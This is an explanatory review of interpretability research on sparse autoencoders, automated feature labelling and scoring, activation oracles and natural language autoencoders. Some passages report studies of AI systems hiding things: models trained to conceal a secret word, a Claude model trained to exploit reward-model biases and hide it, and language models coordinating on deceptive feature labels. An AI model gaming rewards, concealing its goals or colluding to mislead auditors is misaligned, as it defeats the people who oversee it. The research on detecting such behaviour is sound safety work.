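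Unstable features matter less than their number suggests. Switching them off damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than switching off stable features, even though four times as many were switched off to make up for their being active less often. Their descriptions were also more often about fragments of words. As a group, though, they cover much the same part of the activations in every run. Two people can correctly describe the same positions on a map using different directions, one giving distances north and east and the other giving distances north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues think unstable features often differ in this way. They reproduced the effect in artificial data, though this doesn't prove that it explains every case in a real model.

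As a remedy, they pooled the features of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the representations almost as well as an ordinary one. This makes the dictionary more reliable but multiplies the compute needed for training.

Lim and colleagues found a way to estimate stability with less computation. They trained three autoencoders for each of several values of k on the even smaller Pythia-70m, and counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. By this measure, 64 percent of features were stable with k = 64 and 56 percent with k = 128, but only 3 percent with k = 256. They then predicted stability from six statistics of a single run, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was a feature's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours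 in the dictionary. Features with more similar neighbours were more stable, the opposite of what they had expected. The same predictor worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, so researchers may not need to train several autoencoders for each new model.

### Random dictionaries and artificial data

Checking whether an autoencoder's features are stable can reveal a failure even when the features have readable descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the features' descriptions could still score well, but hardly any of the features were stable.

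Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version the dictionary items were random and fixed, and in another the encoder's weights were random and fixed. In a third, each dictionary item had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 when a probe used a few of their features. They scored slightly higher, 0.73 compared with 0.72, on targeted changes to what the model says about a fact. The limit in the third version still allows substantial learning, but the results show that a high score on these tests is poor evidence that training has found the concepts the model uses.

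Researchers can directly check whether sparse autoencoders find the right features by using artificial data, where those features are known. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, into lists of 100 numbers. Four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common features, so the dictionary could easily lack a feature for a rare concept that a researcher is looking for.

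In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built larger artificial datasets in which some features are special cases of others, as a golden retriever is a kind of dog. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested dictionaries so that the first items cover general concepts, performed best on these datasets. In Korznikov's test, it was one of the three designs that recovered under 10 percent of the features. The features in that test had no such hierarchy, which may explain the difference, and it is unclear which dataset is more like a real model. No design tested in *SynthSAEBench* recovered the features perfectly, even though the data fit the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders.

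### Finding what nobody asked about

Partly because of the results on known concepts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these tests missed the method's main use. Detection and steering both start from a concept that someone has specified, but they argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts the researcher doesn't yet know. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise recommends supervised methods for known concepts and sparse autoencoders for exploration.

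Peng and colleagues' clearest example comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to study how a model writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in *rabbit*. A feature for *rabbit* was active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. This suggested that the model chooses the rhyme in advance and then writes the line to fit it, and experiments that changed the features' activations confirmed this.

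The same approach can find differences between models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used features to compare the answers of several chatbots. Grok-4's answers included requests for more details far more often than GPT-5's did, and GPT-OSS-120B's answers contained garbled special characters unusually often.

In another application that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers looked for features that predict how many readers a news headline attracts. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas or searching for telling phrases. The method needed readership figures but no topic labels. Once a feature suggests a concept, such as protests, someone can label the headlines for that concept and use the labels to test the hypothesis. A feature that misses some protest headlines can still point to the right hypothesis,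 though each miss would be an error if the feature were used as a detector.

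## Language models as annotators

Clustering and sparse autoencoders both produce far more unnamed items than people can label by hand. Since 2023, researchers have mostly used language models to name these items, and often to check the names as well.

### ChatGPT and the BERT clusters

Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, used ChatGPT to label clusters made in much the same way as those of Dalvi's team. They divided each layer of BERT and four similar models into 600 clusters and sent ChatGPT the words in each cluster. The prompt asked only for a short and concise label that best describes the list, and offered no categories to choose from. This produced 39,000 labelled clusters, about 140 times the 279 that Dalvi's annotators had judged.

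To check the labels, three people looked at 269 BERT clusters that already had human labels.

| Question | Majority answer | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is ChatGPT's label acceptable? | Yes for 244, no for 25 | 0.71 |
| If so, is it precise? | Yes for 181, no for 60 | 0.34 |
| How does it compare with the human label? | Better for 82, equal for 121, worse for 58 | 0.56 |

About two-thirds of ChatGPT's labels were both acceptable and precise, though the evaluators often disagreed about precision. The comparison with human labels may favour ChatGPT, because the human annotators used codes such as "SEM:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey" where ChatGPT wrote "Terms related to ice hockey".

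ChatGPT's main weakness was assigning a shared topic to words that had only their form in common. It labelled one cluster of hyphenated words "Tennis Scores" and a cluster of third-person verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles". The annotators labelled 16.7 percent of the clusters by spelling or similar properties, compared with 1.1 percent for ChatGPT. Prompting it for letter sequences that the words share corrected all these errors. But someone has to suspect a spelling pattern before using that prompt, or run several prompts on every cluster and choose between the answers.

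A content filter blocked the request in ten cases, including one for a cluster of words about crime and assault. This is a serious problem for research on bias, because Mousi and colleagues also couldn't get a label for racial slurs.

Many labels were also too general to tell clusters apart. In a version of BERT trained further to tag parts of speech, Mousi and colleagues found 17 clusters of numbers, and 14 of them got labels such as "Numerical data" or "List of numbers". Dalvi's annotators, who could read the sentences that the words came from, had separated percentages from sums of money. Mousi and colleagues left those sentences out to save money. Adding ten sentences per cluster corrected 11 of 40 remaining errors, including the label for a cluster of cricket scores.

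ChatGPT also gave accurate labels to 21 of 26 clusters in which the annotators had found no meaning. One of these clusters contained motorsport terms, which the annotators may not have known. But the prompt always requires a label, so ChatGPT may find themes where there are none, as people can.

Mousi and colleagues don't report what the 39,000 labels cost. They cite an earlier estimate that labels from GPT-3 cost 50 to 96 percent less than labels from human annotators on nine language tasks.

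### Explain, simulate, score

Checking a neuron's description takes a person more work than comparing a cluster's label with its list of words, because a neuron has an activation on every token of every text. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated both the description and the check for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL.

The procedure has three steps. First, GPT-4 reads texts in which every token is labeled with the neuron's activation, and writes a short explanation of the neuron. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), these were the 20 texts with the highest activations out of 50,000. One explanation, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". In the second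 step, called simulation, GPT-4 gets only the explanation and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The third step scores the explanation by the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose GPT-4 has two candidate explanations for Neuron A from the earlier example and predicts activations between 0 and 10:

| Word | Real activation | Predicted from "past-tense verbs" | Predicted from "feeding animals" |
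|---|---|---|---|
| She | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| fed | 2.4 | 10 | 10 |
| the | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| ducks | 0.0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Score** | | **0.99** | **0.59** |

The explanation "verbs" would also score 0.99 here, because the sentence contains no verb in another tense. The score therefore depends on which texts the researchers use.

Most of the real scores were low. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same name, over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 percent of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of these neurons weren't very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 in layer 10. GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, and scores fell as the studied model got larger.

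Low scores can come from bad explanations, bad simulations or neurons with no simple meaning. To avoid the last problem, Bills and colleagues searched for directions (combinations of neurons) that GPT-4 could explain well. In layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average. Because the search selected for high scores, this result shows that such directions exist but is weak evidence that the model uses them.

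A correlation also can't show whether the neuron affects the model's output in the way the explanation suggests. Bills and colleagues had a better test, which replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured the change in GPT-2's predictions, but it was too expensive to use widely. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each neuron is active on all texts about the stated concept and no others, and whether changing the neuron changes how the model handles the concept. Even for the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident, error rates were high and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concept.

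### Cheaper scores

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scoring model must make a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced these predictions with yes-or-no questions. The paper studied sparse autoencoder features, which are inactive on nearly all tokens, so knowing where a feature is active gives most of the information.

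The two main tests were detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scoring model reads the explanation and a text, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the scoring model predicts whether the marks are correct. If the explanation is "past-tense verbs", the scoring model should accept *She fed the ducks* with *fed* marked and reject it with *ducks* marked. An explanation that gives the right words but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

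The table shows the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, at 2024 prices.

| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, whole text at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Simulating a whole text at once requires information that the providers of the best closed models don't release, so researchers who use those models have to simulate the text one token at a time.

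Fuzzing and detection, the cheaper tests, predicted human judgement about as well as simulation. People rated how well 81 explanations fitted a total of 700 texts, on a scale from 1 to 4. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. An even cheaper method, which compares numerical summaries of the explanation and the text, costs about $50 per 100,000 features, but its correlation was only 0.32.

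Writing explanations costs much less than checking them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that explaining a million features would cost $200, with Llama 3.1 70B reading 40 short texts per feature. This looks low, since reading the texts alone would cost over $400 at the price per token implied by their scoring estimates. Checking the explanations by fuzzing would still cost far more, at $6,760. Researchers on a small budget may be tempted to generate explanations without checking them.

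The choice of the 40 texts affected the explanations more than the choice of model did. Explanations based only on the strongest activations were specific but didn't fit weaker ones, while explanations based on the full range were often too broad. Claude's explanations were not much better than Llama's, and both were similar to a person's.

Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple theme. They scored explanations of such features by strengthening the feature and testing whether the explanation fitted the text the model then wrote. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test.

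### What people cost

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) paid three interpretability experts $70 an hour to judge machine-written explanations. The experts took between 0.75 and 1.08 minutes per feature to decide whether the explanations were right, or what was wrong with them. That is $0.88 to $1.26 per feature, excluding training and breaks, compared with less than one cent for fuzzing with Llama. For all 16,384 features in the study, the experts would cost $14,000 to $21,000, and fuzzing about $110.

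Automatic methods are not always cheaper. Token-by-token simulation with Claude costs $2.19 per feature, more than the experts cost. The experts also did a different task. They compared three explanations and looked for the cause of any failure, while a score only measures how well one explanation fits.

Crowd workers are an alternative to experts, and *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) reduced the cost of using them in a study of two vision models. Most inputs provide little evidence about whether an explanation is right, so the study showed raters mainly the informative ones and corrected the result for this selection. This cut the cost by a factor of about 30. A statistical method for combining ratings from unreliable raters then cut the number of ratings by a further factor of about five. Together, these methods would reduce the cost of a $10,000 evaluation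 to less than $100.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that earlier crowd studies saved money by showing people only the inputs that activate a neuron most. This method can't detect an explanation that is too broad. If a neuron responds only to past-tense verbs, for example, the explanation "verbs" fits every input that activates it. To find the mistake, raters also have to see verbs that don't activate the neuron.

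### High scores without the explanation

Even a test that includes inactive examples can contain clues to the right answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 sets of fuzzing results for 500 random features of GPT-2 Small. The results came from Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up features and their labels. The site cuts each active example to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the ninth token is the most active in 91.3 percent of them. In inactive examples, the marks hardly ever fall on that token.

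Chen therefore tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked and ignores both the explanation and the words. The rule's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and inactive examples, was 97.9 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models given the explanations.

The stored results don't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. If the marks in inactive examples had been placed at random instead, the rule would reach 88.0 percent, which is not clearly better than the language models. But a rule that only counts the marks reaches 96.9 percent wherever they are placed.

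OpenAI's data has a similar problem, because the texts with the highest activations come first. Predicting that a neuron is active throughout the first five texts and inactive in the rest gives a correlation of 0.227 on a sample of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, so the comparison somewhat favors the rule.

The language models probably didn't use these clues much. In the few fuzzing examples where the position of the mark pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it. Chen also found no evidence that the clue changes which features score highest. Scoring models trained on such data are at greater risk of relying on the clues. One small scorer kept 83 percent of its performance when trained without any explanations.

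On ordinary texts cut at random points, where position gives no clue, a commercial scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. The explanations therefore contain real information. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation.

An accurate explanation can also score well yet reveal little about what the model has learned. Chen cites Heap and colleagues, who found that these scores are good even for sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights. Gerasimov's team saw the same with an untrained GPT-2. This is probably because even a random network gives each token its own representation, so a feature can respond reliably to one word, and a language model can easily describe such a feature.

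### Labels across languages and scripts

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests whether a feature responds to the concept in its label however the concept is written. It uses Serbian because a program can convert the language's Latin and Cyrillic alphabets into each other without loss. The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian in both alphabets, with rewordings that native speakers checked.

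Karne selected features of Gemma-3-27B that were active on both the English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose labels, written by Claude Sonnet, described a topic or meaning. The table shows how often, in percent, these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Version | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Russian, original | 16.6 | 15.4 |
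| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8 | 25.6 |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3 | 34.6 |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. A safety team relying on a feature labelled "deception" could similarly miss deception in a less common language, and nothing in the label would indicate the gap.

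The selection partly explains the gap between Serbian and the other two languages, because every selected feature had already responded to a version of the sentence in English and in Russian. It can't explain the difference between the two alphabets. But Karne counted a feature as active only if it was active on the last token, so some of the features counted as misses may have responded earlier in the sentence.

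Labels from Gemini gave nearly the same results, and Karne concludes that the problem is with the features rather than the annotating model. A person shown the same top examples would probably have made the same mistake. The feature for *living room* that missed the French phrase had a similar problem. Karne suggests showing the annotating model examples in several languages.

### One neuron, several labels

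A single label is also misleading if a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, therefore give each neuron five labels. They collect 1,000 texts that strongly activate the neuron, divide them into five clusters by meaning, and have Gemini 1.5 Pro label each cluster. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning got labels about quantities, articles and opinions, among others.

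To score a label, a language model writes ten texts that fit it. The score is the AUROC when the neuron's activation is used to tell these texts from random ones, where 0.5 is chance. The table compares PRISM with earlier methods that give each neuron only one label.

| Studied units | One label | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
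| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the last column, which gives the score for the best of five labels, but the best of five would usually beat a single label even if the method were no better. The average is a fairer comparison, and on average the five labels scored no better than one label. If all five named real meanings of the neuron, all five should score well. Some may be meaningless, since the method always makes five clusters, however many meanings a neuron has.

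Seven participants read PRISM's clusters for eight neurons and features and rated how similar the clusters' meanings were. Their ratings mostly matched PRISM's own measure of which units have several meanings, but eight units is a small sample.

### Agents that revise their explanations

Most automatic methods label a feature once, from a fixed set of examples. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an AI agent test the explanation with experiments. The agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs the studied model on them, and revises the explanation where the predictions fail. This can correct mistakes that more examples of the same kind would not. For example, an ordinary label described one feature as "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology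 and troubleshooting", while the revised explanation was informal French phrasing in texts about technology and troubleshooting.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked the original explanation and up to four revisions on seven measures. A revision came first for 63.5 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet, which was tested on only 60 features. These results are weaker than they seem, because a revision would come first 80 percent of the time if the original and four revisions were all equally good. The agent also used the seven measures to decide what to revise. Better evidence would compare only the final revision with the original, on a test the agent had no access to.

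Another remedy is to restrict the language of the labels. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free text with structured descriptions. These were as accurate as ordinary labels but shorter and more consistent, and they helped people predict what a feature does. Consistent labels would also help with clusters that now share a vague name such as "Numerical data".

### Experts and automatic scores

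Kim's team built DECODE to reintroduce human judgement where it is most useful. For each of 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B, it shows explanations by three language models, how closely they agree, and three scores for each explanation. An expert judges a small number of features, and a classifier extends these judgements to the rest.

All three experts found that only about half of the features were well explained. The main problem was that 43 to 46 percent of the features had no coherent pattern for the annotating model to describe, so a better prompt can't fix their explanations.

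An expert could see some failures only by comparing two features. One feature was active on words beginning with *sta*, such as *station* and *Stanford*, but not on *state*, which activated a different feature. The second feature's label, "references to 'state'", was accurate, but the division between the two features made little sense.

To measure the value of the experts, Kim and colleagues compared them with a program that used only the automatic scores. The experts recognised 67 to 87 percent of the incoherent features, while the program recognised 10 percent and classed most of the rest as well explained. But the experts were worse than the program at recognising good explanations. Averaged over all five categories, the program had an F₁ score of 0.36, and each expert scored between 0.37 and 0.41.

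The three experts' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 individually and 0.62 combined. They did much better than the automatic scores, but were hard to extend to features the experts hadn't seen. The classifier's extensions of them scored only 0.23 to 0.29.

### Where the supervision went

In these methods, a language model names the clusters and features, and people check only a sample of the names. The methods still depend on human supervision, because the model learned from text that people wrote and, for chatbots, from people's ratings of its answers. Part-of-speech taggers also depend on earlier human work, but a tagger comes with a published scheme, and researchers can measure its errors against human tags. ChatGPT has no guidelines for deciding whether to name a cluster "Numerical data" or "Cricket Scores".

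The annotating model may also share the blind spots of the model it describes, since both learn largely from the same kinds of web text. Karne cites figures of 40 to 45 percent for English and less than 0.3 percent for Serbian in a large web collection. An annotating model trained on such data may be least able to recognise patterns in the languages that the studied model represents badly.

Using several annotating models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their three models may agree because of shared biases, and add automatic scores as a second check. But Llama produced two of the three scores and wrote one of the explanations, and the researchers didn't measure how much bias the models share. The reference answers weren't fully independent either. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the features along with one of the researchers, who read its reasons before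 settling on the final answers. In the same study, an expert who read the explanations before the examples later had to correct three judgements. Kim and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models coordinated to give features deceptive labels, which would be a problem if an AI system helped audit a similar one.

Shared errors are easier to detect when the right answer is known. Atkinson and Feucht describe a test by Singh, Hsu and colleagues, who built artificial units that respond to texts fitting a chosen description, such as "contains sarcasm". An automatic method recovered 88 percent of the descriptions, and about 67 percent when the units were noisy or the texts were restricted. The texts came from the dataset that supplied the descriptions, which probably made the task easier. People had also written all the descriptions, so the test can't measure how well a language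 model describes a concept that nobody has put into words. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that some neurons may represent such concepts.

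## Training a model to describe activations in words

A language model usually explains a neuron or feature from texts that activate that neuron or feature. Researchers have also trained language models to take a representation itself as input, in place of a word, and describe what it encodes. Each description explains one token in one text, rather than one neuron across many texts. Such training would normally require representations paired with correct descriptions, which nobody can write because people can't read a list of thousands of numbers.

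### Questions with known answers

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) got around this by asking questions they could answer from the text. An activation oracle is a copy of the studied model with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the representations being asked about at the placeholders. If the representations come from a film review and the question is whether the review is positive, an existing dataset of labelled reviews supplies the answer.

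The training questions came from three sources. Some asked about instructions that a model had received, such as "act like a pirate". Others came from seven labelled datasets. The rest asked for the tokens just before or after the chosen ones, which requires only raw text. Training on about a million examples took 10 hours of computing time on a high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

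Karvonen and colleagues then tested an oracle on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word, such as *moon*, but never says it. The oracle had never received representations from models altered in this way. It named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method.

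*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) argues that oracles can learn only from cases where researchers can find out what a representation encodes. For everything else, such as whether a model suspects that it is being tested, researchers have to hope that the training carries over. The question also gives the oracle a cue. If someone asks whether the model thinks a user is a Russian speaker, the oracle can give a plausible answer without using the representation.

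*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes such problems in the public oracles for Qwen3. Their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when asked for details, the oracles confidently made them up. Many apparent successes were due to text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the words near the token and paraphrases them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest but significant improvements from training on questions that can be answered from the representation but not by text inversion.

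### A round trip through text

Fraser-Taliente's team at Anthropic developed a method that doesn't use questions, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of two networks, both made from copies of the studied model. The verbalizer receives a representation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and predicts the original representation from it. As with a sparse autoencoder, the goal of training is accurate reconstruction, but text takes the place of the feature activations.

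Write h for a representation, z for the verbalizer's explanation and R(z) for the representation that the reconstructor builds from it. Both networks learn to make the same loss as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The average covers many representations and the various explanations that the verbalizer might write for each. The researchers first rescale every representation to a length of 1. Suppose the representation of *beam* in *He ducks under the beam* is (0, 1), and the verbalizer tries three explanations:

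| Explanation | Rebuilt representation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Someone avoids an obstacle | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.08 |
| A sentence about a building | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 |
| A sentence about animals | (0.96, 0.28) | 1.44 |

The reconstructor learns from these examples by adjusting its weights so that its outputs move closer to (0, 1). The verbalizer can't learn this way because its output is a series of separate word choices, which can't be shifted by a small amount. It is instead trained with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward is the negative of the error. In the versions for open models, the algorithm compares each reward with the group average, which is −0.64 in the example, so the first two explanations become more likely and the third less likely. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far from how it was at the start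 of this stage.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average representation. Suppose there are only two representations. The reconstructor rebuilds (0, 1) with an error of 0.08, and rebuilds (1, 0) as (0.8, 0.6), with an error of 0.40. The loss is then 0.24. The average representation is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.5 from each, so the variance explained is 1 − 0.24/0.5 = 0.52. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

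### Summaries to imitate

The loss doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a representation in place of a word. In some early experiments that used reinforcement learning from the start, the explanations became garbled even though the reconstruction improved.

To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a text up to a certain token and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer then learns to produce this list from the token's representation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the representation from the list. The warm start usually brings the fraction of variance explained to 0.3 or 0.4.

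The summaries are machine-written labels. Claude never sees the representation, so each summary is a guess about how the studied model represents the text. Only the second stage of training uses no labels, and it starts from these guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The style of Claude's summaries persists through the rest of the training, and other traits may too.

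### Hypotheses from the explanations

After full training, the NLAs for three Claude models explained between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variance. The researchers also checked whether the explanations mentioned facts that a representation probably encodes, such as a user's occupation. Scores on these checks rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a set of classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 percent. This NLA explained the least variance of the three but had the best results on four of the five tests, so variance explained is a poor way to compare the NLAs of different models.

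Because the two networks train together, they could develop a hidden code in which, for example, sentence order carries information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow over training.

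The explanations were most useful for suggesting causes that nobody had thought of. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian even before the word *vodka* appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. The researchers look for other evidence before accepting an explanation.

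The researchers also tested some explanations by editing them. When Opus 4.6 completed the couplet about a carrot, the explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The earlier work on rhymes had found a rabbit feature at the same point. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, changed related words to match, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two outputs to the model's representation at that point. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, usually to *mouse* or *house*.

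### False claims about the text

Many claims in the explanations are false. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims against the source texts, it found support for 64 percent of claims about themes, 28 percent of those about named people or things, and 24 percent of those about details such as quotations. False claims were usually related to the text. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean history mentioned a historical work that the passage didn't cite. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

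Claims were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for recurring themes. This finding covers only claims that anyone can check against the text. The error rate is unknown for claims that can't be checked this way, such as a claim that the model is trying to mislead a grader.

### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

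In the most realistic test, an AI agent had to discover what was wrong with a model. Marks and colleagues had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on text that included invented documents about an Oxford study, which supposedly listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide this. To succeed, the agent had to find out that the model had learned about the biases and was exploiting them.

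Bricken and colleagues had earlier given such an agent a sparse autoencoder. The agent succeeded with an autoencoder trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. A sparse autoencoder learns features for concepts that are common in its training text, and generic text rarely discusses the biases of reward models. Even the successful version had limited practical use, since an auditor who has the documents can search them directly.

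Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text. With the autoencoder, the agent found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for their common cause. With the NLA, it could also identify the cause, without access to the model's training data. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, and the NLA's explanations described the habit as a known bias of reward models. Some explanations named the Oxford study.

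The NLA had an advantage because its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge from the invented documents. This advantage can help an auditor, but it makes the result weaker evidence about the representations, since the verbalizer's output may have come from its own weights. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, cites a finding by Li and colleagues that verbalizers' descriptions often reflect their own knowledge instead of the studied model's.

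The choice of layer also helped, because the researchers used one where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a later layer produced descriptions of individual biases but not of their common cause. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found.

### A warm start with false descriptions

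If the verbalizer begins by imitating Claude's guesses, its accuracy may depend on how good those guesses are. Denamganaï describes an experiment that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The experimenters trained one NLA normally and another with a warm start on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. A language model then judged how many of the claims in the NLAs' explanations were plausible, meaning true of the text.

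| Warm start | Variance explained | Plausible claims after warm start (percent) | Plausible claims after full training (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21 | 7.6 |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

The two versions rebuilt the representations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other, so high variance explained is not evidence that the claims are true. Reinforcement learning also made the normal version less accurate than it was after the warm start.

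Reinforcement learning removed some kinds of error. In a related test, Claude ended every description with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space and, being the same for every representation, didn't help reconstruction. A false claim that varies with the text can help.

The experiment used only a fifth of the usual number of documents, and it can't show that larger NLAs are as unreliable as this one. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was right about 64 percent of themes and 24 percent of details, although its variance explained was only 0.61. Different models judged the claims in the two studies, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The false descriptions also still carried some information. Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and the part of an explanation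 about the last token contributes most to the reconstruction.

### Identifying a representation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such failures are built into the method. The reconstructor needs a text that identifies the representation, and a text can do this without describing it accurately. Similarly, a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to find that person, but be wrong about what the suspect did.

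Suppose an explanation says that a representation is associated with words such as *sorry*, and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the representation. If the second part were replaced with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new words changed the rebuilt representation. The false claim might therefore score as well as the true one. This argument is similar to the proof that the loss used in contrast-consistent search need not favour truth.

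Šekrst and Geld contrast this with tests that change the model. When researchers asked Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered *Austin*. The researchers replaced it with a feature for California, and the model answered *Sacramento*. The replacement would probably have failed if the original feature had not stood for Texas or the model had not used it.

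One of Fraser-Taliente's results seems to contradict the argument, because deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's content, and that deleting true claims does the most harm because they are the closest. The deleted claims were also all about the text, so the test provides no evidence about claims that describe the model's reasoning.

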